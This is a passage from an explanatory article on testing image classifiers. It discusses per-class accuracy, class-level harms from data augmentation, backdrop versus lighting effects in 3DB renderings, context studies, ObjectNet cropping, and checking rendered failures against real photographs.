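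Every image in one row of an object-by-environment table shows the same object, so the row's accuracy doesn't depend on how common that object is in the test set, but it does depend on how readily the classifier uses the object's label. If a classifier starts labelling most round fruit "orange", accuracy rises in the Orange row and falls in the Lemon row, even if the classifier is no better at telling the two apart. A tester should therefore also count how often the classifier gives each label to the wrong object.

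An accuracy gap can also come from comparing an average with a best case. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022), in *Objaverse*, rendered each object from 12 random angles and tested several versions of CLIP. One version labelled 29.1% of the images correctly but recognised 52.3% of the objects from at least one angle. Deitke and colleagues took the higher figure to represent a standard view and concluded from the gap that accuracy degrades dramatically at unusual angles.

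The size of that gap depends on the number of angles. It would be zero with one angle per object and probably larger with more than 12, because each extra angle gives the model another chance to recognise the object. The angle matters, since nothing else changed between images of the same object. On objects that the model recognised at least once, it was right from 56% of the angles. But to measure how much an unusual angle lowers accuracy, a tester would have to render the usual view and compare the two.

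### A better average with worse classes

A change in training can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some classes. A common example is *data augmentation*, which randomly alters images during training to make the training data more varied. Random cropping, for instance, cuts out part of each image and enlarges it but keeps the original label.

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compares each of five networks trained with random cropping to each of five trained without it, for 25 pairings. In an average pairing, cropping lowered accuracy for 12.3% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many of these losses were probably due to chance, because only 17 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the pairings. Among those 17, accuracy fell 22 points for "cassette player" and 13.6 for "academic gown".

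A 2022 study by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun drew more attention to the problem by finding that strong cropping can lower accuracy on individual classes by up to 20 points. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) followed up by training ResNet-50 networks with crops of different minimum sizes and identifying the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most.

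| Training | All classes (%) | 50 worst-hit classes (%) | Other 950 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cropping (at least 60% of the picture) | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Strong cropping (at least 8% of the picture) | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Strong cropping, except for classes that lost accuracy | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Strong cropping, but adjusted for 50 classes with more false alarms | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

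Strong cropping raises average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy by 5.2 points on the 50 classes that Kirichenko and colleagues picked for their losses. Part of that drop may be chance because of how they picked the classes. They defined a class's loss as its best accuracy at any crop size minus its accuracy with the strongest cropping. This difference can never be negative, so random variation alone would produce some losses.

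The labels explain more of the drop, because ImageNet gives each picture only one, even when several would be right. With corrected labels that allow more than one answer, the drop for the same 50 classes shrank from about five points to one. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For "barn spider", accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but with the corrected labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

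Some losses remained, and Kirichenko and colleagues trace them to confusion between related classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but the training label is still "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars and accuracy on "wheel" falls. Of the confusions they examined, about 53% were between similar things, such as a violin and a cello, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% involved labels with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% involved unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

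This explains why the obvious repair failed. Balestriero and colleagues had switched off the augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy, which lowers accuracy on the 50 classes to 43% (see table). Switching it off for "wheel" doesn't change the crops of cars, which cause the confusion. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for the classes that the network had started to assign wrongly more often, such as "car". This recovered just under half of the loss and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points.

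They recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the images of each class that each model misses and the images it wrongly assigns to that class.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends work on the problem to methods that combine training images, and *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) also addresses it. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm by how much augmentation widens the range of class accuracies. It proposes a training method and reports, from tests on five datasets, that the method reduces this widening. The range can also narrow because the best class gets worse, so a tester should also look at each class's accuracy.

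### When to use an average

Averages are still the best summary for some purposes because they are much steadier than single cells. In the invented table, the standard error is about 4.1 points for a typical cell, 1.6 for an environment's average, and 0.7 for the overall average. The lowest measured cell is even less reliable than a typical cell because of the winner's curse.

Averages are also the right way to estimate how many errors users will face. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a user's images shows a mug on the pier. Raising accuracy in that cell from 4% to 100% would prevent about one error per 1,000 images. If a fifth of the images come from Hall, raising accuracy there by just five points would prevent 10. When some errors do more harm than others, the tester can multiply each cell's error rate by its share in use and by the harm an error does, then add the results to get the expected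 loss.

A worst-case figure can also mislead, because it ignores everything except the lowest value. The lowest cell in the invented table is Mug in Pier, at 4%. If accuracy for Orange in Mountain rose from 22% to 88%, matching its accuracy in Yard, the worst cell would still be at 4% and the worst environment's average would still be 35%. The overall average would reflect the improvement, but it would rise by only about 1.9 points, which is easy to overlook.

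The worst case deserves more weight when a single error can do serious harm, or when the errors always affect the same people. Someone who works on the pier gets the wrong label about two times out of three, and better results in the yard don't help them. Kirichenko and colleagues note that in some applications, giving up accuracy on some classes for a better average would be unethical.

A compromise is to average the lowest fifth of the cells. In the invented table, those seven cells average 16.6%, and five of them belong to Mug, so even this figure mostly describes one object. The tester should measure this average on fresh images, since the first batch determined which cells to include. For a table of 35 cells, it is simpler to print every accuracy alongside the overall average and its weights.

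## From a bad environment to the cause of failure

Pier has the lowest average accuracy in the invented table, but a tester can't determine from the average why the classifier fails there. The light might be too dim, or the classifier might mistake something in the backdrop for the object. Dim light calls for darker training images or exposure correction, while a distracting backdrop calls for training images with more varied surroundings.

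### Separating the backdrop from the light

Each 3DB panorama both lights the object and serves as its backdrop, so the accuracy gap between "factory yard" and "gray pier" could come from either the light or the backdrop. Rendering more images in the same two places would measure the gap more precisely but would not show its cause.

To find out, a tester can pair each backdrop with each place's light and render the same objects in the same poses under all four combinations. Suppose the classifier has these average accuracies, in per cent, on the seven invented objects.

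| Backdrop | Yard's light | Pier's light |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | 72.9 | 48.1 |
| Pier | 65.0 | 35.0 |

Switching to Pier's light lowers accuracy by 24.8 points in front of Yard's backdrop and by 30 in front of Pier's, an average of 27.4. Switching to Pier's backdrop lowers it by 7.9 points in Yard's light and by 13.1 in Pier's, an average of 10.5. The two averages add up to the whole gap of 37.9 points, and the light accounts for 72% of it, so in this example brighter photographs would help more than a tidier pier.

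A tester could write a custom 3DB control that takes the light from one panorama and the backdrop from another. This doesn't require a new renderer, because 3DB gives users full access to Blender, the program that does the rendering. Leclerc and colleagues show a similar control that simulates daylight at different times of day.

In the mixed images, the shading on the object may not match the shadows in the backdrop. If accuracy were lower in both mixed combinations than in either original place, this mismatch would be the likely reason. Shiny objects also bring part of the old backdrop into the picture, as when a metal drill in Pier's light reflects the pier, so matte objects give a cleaner comparison.

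### One mug in 408 environments

With only two places, a tester can't see what bad environments have in common. Leclerc and colleagues could look for shared features because they studied a single coffee mug in 408 environments. ResNet-18 did best on the mug in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building".

One would expect the opposite from a classifier that relies on context, since people keep mugs indoors. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the best backdrops tended to be uncluttered, so they measured each backdrop's complexity by applying a filter that highlights edges and averaging the brightness of the result. The network misclassified the mug more often on the more complex backdrops. It also named objects that weren't there. Its second most common answer was "birdhouse" when the mug was in front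 of a pond and "traffic light" when it was in front of a sidewalk.

The correlation makes edges useful for predicting where this mug will be hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that they cause the errors. Indoor scenes probably have more edges than open fields, but they are also lit by lamps instead of daylight and contain more objects that the classifier could label instead of the mug. Any of these differences could produce the correlation.

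To tell whether edges, competing objects or light is causing the failures, a tester could keep the light the same and change only the backdrop. Blurring the backdrop removes both its edges and its recognisable objects. Cutting it into small squares and shuffling them breaks up the objects but keeps most of the edges. If accuracy rises only with blurring, the edges are the likely problem. If it rises about as much with shuffling, the likely problem is competing objects. If neither change helps, the light is the next thing to check.

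One result suggests that a clean backdrop is not enough. The network recognised 3DB's mug in only 13.4% of images with a plain white background, which has no edges. The comparison with the 408 environments is loose, because the poses and light differed. Leclerc and colleagues also tested only one mug this way. Its silhouette may be hard to pick out among the edges of a room, while an orange would still stand out by its colour.

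### Whether the mug result fits reliance on context

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect of context with far more objects. They erased the main objects from ImageNet photographs and used a program to fill the gaps with plausible scenery. Then they pasted up to four cut-out objects from each of 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

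For each picture, they calculated how far the new object's class was from the class of the erased one. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each class, and related classes tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For two classes with vectors u and v, the distance is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues combined the distances from ten classifiers and used them to rank all classes for each background. On a background that once showed a hen, other birds rank close and most household objects rank far away.

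Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It was 14.5 points lower on average in the farthest 25 ranks than in the nearest 25, and the drop ranged from 9 to 19 points across models. Some of this came from the choice of objects, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise anywhere and may have been more common at large distances. Bersch and colleagues still found a decline of 9.9 points after adjusting for the difficulty of each background and cut-out and for the object's size and position.

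These pictures also avoid part of the problem with 3DB's panoramas. The cut-outs keep the light of their original photographs, so the new background doesn't change how the object is lit. However, the object and scene may differ in light or style more often in distant pairings. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this visual mismatch from a mismatch in meaning.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues counted the steps between classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, accuracy fell and then rose. Accuracy declined steadily when the distance reflected how classifiers tell classes apart. Bersch and colleagues have not tested whether people would judge the same pairings to be far apart.

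Other parts of the study show more directly that models use context. When the object was erased, six of the models still identified it from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Replacing the object's surroundings with black, white or random noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs.

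The mug in 3DB seems at first to contradict this, because fields and mountains were among its best environments even though a mug seems out of place there. The contrast looks even sharper when Bersch and colleagues split their results by background. Accuracy fell clearly with distance on 129 of the 260 backgrounds, mostly nature scenes. It clearly rose on 25, and weak or reversed effects were more common in scenes with buildings, rooms or people.

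But Bersch and colleagues compared different objects on the same background, while Leclerc and colleagues compared the same mug on different backgrounds. An invented example, with accuracies in per cent, shows how both results can be true.

| Object | Field | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | 80 | 50 |
| Mug | 65 | 55 |

The classifier recognizes the mug more accurately in the field than in the kitchen, as in 3DB's study. Within each place, though, it is more accurate on the object that belongs there, as in the study by Bersch and colleagues. Both objects are harder to recognize in the kitchen, perhaps because it is cluttered, and this difference outweighs the advantage the mug gets from a familiar setting.

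A study with one mug can't reveal this pattern, so the mug result is compatible with reliance on context but isn't evidence for it. To test both ideas, a tester would need to compare the mug's accuracy with that of several other objects in each environment.

Bersch and colleagues also read off which class each of the 196 image patches in ViT-B/16 favoured and compared this with the network's final answer. As the distance grew, most of the extra errors were cases in which few patches detected the object. In other errors, many patches favoured the right class but the network gave a different answer. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five.

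Bersch and colleagues then tried a rule that sometimes replaced the network's first choice with its second, based partly on how tightly the supporting patches clustered. It corrected 4,277 of these near misses and made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy on the 75,000 pictures rose by 5.7 percentage points. They chose the rule's settings using the same pictures, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. They also caution that the experiment doesn't show why the network fails to combine the evidence from its patches.

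### Changing only what is in the mug

Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 did worse when the mug's interior was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the network partly relied on it. They came closer to a cause by changing only the mug's contents.

To test this, they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They rendered the mixtures in one virtual studio, from a grid of viewpoints that showed the mug's interior. The network's prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

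At a given viewpoint, only the liquid changed, so the liquid must have caused the change in the answer. The study of 408 environments covers many more places, but it can't support a similar causal claim about edges.

The figure of 20.7% needs some care, because it depends on how many liquids the researchers tried. If each of ten mixtures had an independent 15% chance of changing the answer, it would stay constant at

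0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

of viewpoints. Real mixtures resemble one another, so their effects aren't independent, but adding more of them can only lower the figure. A change of answer may also be a switch from one wrong label to another. To find out how much coffee helps, one would compare the network's accuracy with coffee and with each other liquid.

The experiment also doesn't show that the network learned to associate mugs with coffee from ImageNet's photographs. Pure coffee is darker than milk, and the network may respond to the contrast between the liquid and the mug. Testing whether the photographs are responsible would require training a second network on the same set without the photographs of mugs with coffee in them. If the liquid mattered much less to that network, the training photographs would be the likely cause.

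The team similarly replaced objects' surfaces with seven animal skins. On images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, the new textures reduced accuracy by 90–95%. Starting from correct images exaggerates the loss a little, since accuracy could only fall. Such a large drop is still strong evidence that the network relied on surface texture, because each object kept its shape.

### What cropping changes

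Found or staged photographs rarely differ in only one respect. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) reports that models' accuracy on its photographs of household objects was 40 to 45 points lower than on other benchmarks. The dataset varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints by design, so any of them could contribute to the drop.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) argued that much of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet came from showing the models whole scenes. Most ImageNet photographs contain a single object, while many in ObjectNet show several. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the 113 classes that the two datasets share, and tested six networks on the cropped images.

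Cropping raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the published results. The gain was 20 to 30 points when Borji ran both the full and the cropped images through his own code, which is a fairer comparison because both sets went through the same steps. His scores on full images were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

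Borji still considers ObjectNet a hard test. He estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. He also found photographs with wrong labels, dim light or hands covering the object, and some objects that people would struggle to name. These problems could explain part of the remaining gap.

Barbu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their original paper describes ObjectNet's objects as largely centred and unobstructed, which makes them easier in that respect than ImageNet's. The photographs could still be cluttered, because a centred object can have many others around it. But in the first version of his analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji says he had not measured whether ObjectNet's photographs contain more objects.

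Cropping removes clutter, but it also makes the object look bigger if the crop and the full picture are resized to the same dimensions. Borji resized both to 224 by 224 pixels in his test with distorted images, and he probably did the same in the main comparison. For another experiment, he used photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, in which the box covered about a third of the picture. Enlarging such a crop to full size makes the object about 1.75 times as wide and as tall. Size alone can strongly affect accuracy, as the results for camera distance in MAPS showed.

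To separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of object size, a tester could first cover everything outside the box in grey and leave the object at its original size. Any gain in accuracy would come from removing the surroundings. Enlarging the object afterwards would show the effect of size.

The COCO experiment does address another possible explanation, that crops help only because they look more like the networks' training photographs. Borji fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-18, one on full pictures, one on crops and one on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each on the same kind of image. They scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, so crops helped even when training and test images matched. The difference between crops and cut-out objects is too small to mean much, because with only 300 test images each score has a standard error of over two points.

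### How often people guess the cause correctly

Before running any of these experiments, a tester has to guess what might be wrong, usually by looking at the failures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how reliable such guesses are. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli for the study.

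Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, searched for groups of similar photographs in which the network often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made other groups by randomly picking photographs in which the network had missed the object. There were 20 groups of each type. Fifteen computer science students with some experience in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, with up to 20 photographs per group, without knowing how each group had been made. They described the kind of photograph on which they thought the network did worse, such as broccoli on a pizza.

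For each description, the researchers then used CLIP to rank other photographs, checked by hand which ones fitted, and kept at most 40. A guess counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 points lower than on a sample of 100 photographs of the same kind of object. Of the 180 guesses, 136 had at least 15 matching photographs, which was enough to test them.

| Source of the photographs | Correct guesses (%) | Standard error (points) |
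|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 6.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 7.9 |
| Domino | 73 | 6.8 |
| All | 51 | 4.3 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The check is also noisy. With 15 matching photographs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured gap is about 13 points, so a guess with a true gap of 15 or 25 points could easily end up on the wrong side of the limit.

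Guesses that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct than guesses overall. Among guesses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all guesses about such groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the failures within a larger set of similar photographs. Someone who sees 20 pictures of broccoli on pizza in which the network missed the broccoli may conclude that pizza is the problem, although the network recognises broccoli on most other pizzas.

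People also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all gave different ones for 30%. The students could not look up more photographs to refine their ideas, and some said that doing so would have helped.

A tester who opens the images of Orange in Mountain faces the same difficulty, since 78 of the 100 are errors. If many of the errors show the orange in front of pale rock, it is worth checking how often the 22 successes do too. If pale rock is equally common in both groups, it doesn't explain the failures. If it is more common among the errors, the tester can render new images with and without pale rock behind the orange, using the same poses and light.

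### Recreating renderings as photographs

A cause found in renderings may be a quirk of the renderer. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues built a detailed 3D model of a real studio, including its lighting, and rendered objects they owned inside it. For each object, they selected five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then arranged the real objects to match and photographed them with a phone.

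The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. If the two results were unrelated, they would agree in 50% of cases, because the renderings were chosen so that the network classified half of them correctly. The 85% agreement therefore shows that many of the failures in the renderings also occur when someone recreates the same scene with real objects.

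Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for objects with simpler surfaces. The 3D scans don't capture how metal reflects light, and Leclerc and colleagues suggest that modeling surfaces more accurately might help. But with ten photographs per object, the differences are uncertain. The Wilson interval is 60% to 98% for agreement on nine of ten photographs, and 40% to 89% for seven of ten.

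The check covers single scenes in one room. It can't show whether real photographs would reproduce an average accuracy, because the team chose equal numbers of successes and failures instead of sampling poses at random. It also can't show whether one real place is worse than another, the way "gray pier" was worse than "factory yard" in the renderings.

A rough calculation shows how the errors in simulation could affect such a comparison. Suppose the agreement is 85% for both correct and incorrect renderings, in every place. If the accuracy in renderings is a, the accuracy in photographs is

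0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.7a.

Yard's average would fall from 72.9% to 66%, and Pier's would rise from 35% to 39.5%. The gap would shrink from 37.9 points to 26.5, but Pier would still be clearly worse. If the renderer rendered light less accurately on the pier than in the yard, the agreement would differ between the two places, and the real gap could be larger or smaller.

To test the averages directly, a tester would photograph each of the seven objects 15 times in each of the two places, choosing the poses at random before seeing any results. With these 210 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points, which is small enough to confirm a gap of 26.5 points for these seven objects.
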